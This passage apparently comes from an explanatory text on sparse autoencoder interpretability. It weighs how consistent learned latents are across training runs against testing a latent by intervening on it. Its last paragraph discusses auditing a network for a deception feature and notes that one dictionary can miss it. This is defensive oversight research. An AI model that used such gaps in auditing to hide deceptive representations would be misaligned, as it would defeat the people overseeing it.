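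Song and colleagues reply that a practical description is more useful if its parts are stable, and that a circuit built from latents that change between runs is hard to check. But they accept that for a single applied project, longer training or a wider search over settings may be a better use of computing time than measuring consistency.

Their argument is strongest for public SAEs, whose labelled latents many people will reuse. It is weaker for a researcher who finds a latent in one run and tests its effect by intervening in the network. If changing the latent's direction reliably changes the network's behaviour, that result holds even if no other run contains the same latent.

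An auditor who finds no latent for deception in one dictionary can't conclude that the network doesn't represent deception, because a dictionary trained with another seed might contain one. A more consistent method wouldn't solve this, since every run could miss the same rare feature. Searching several different dictionaries gives the auditor more chances to find it.
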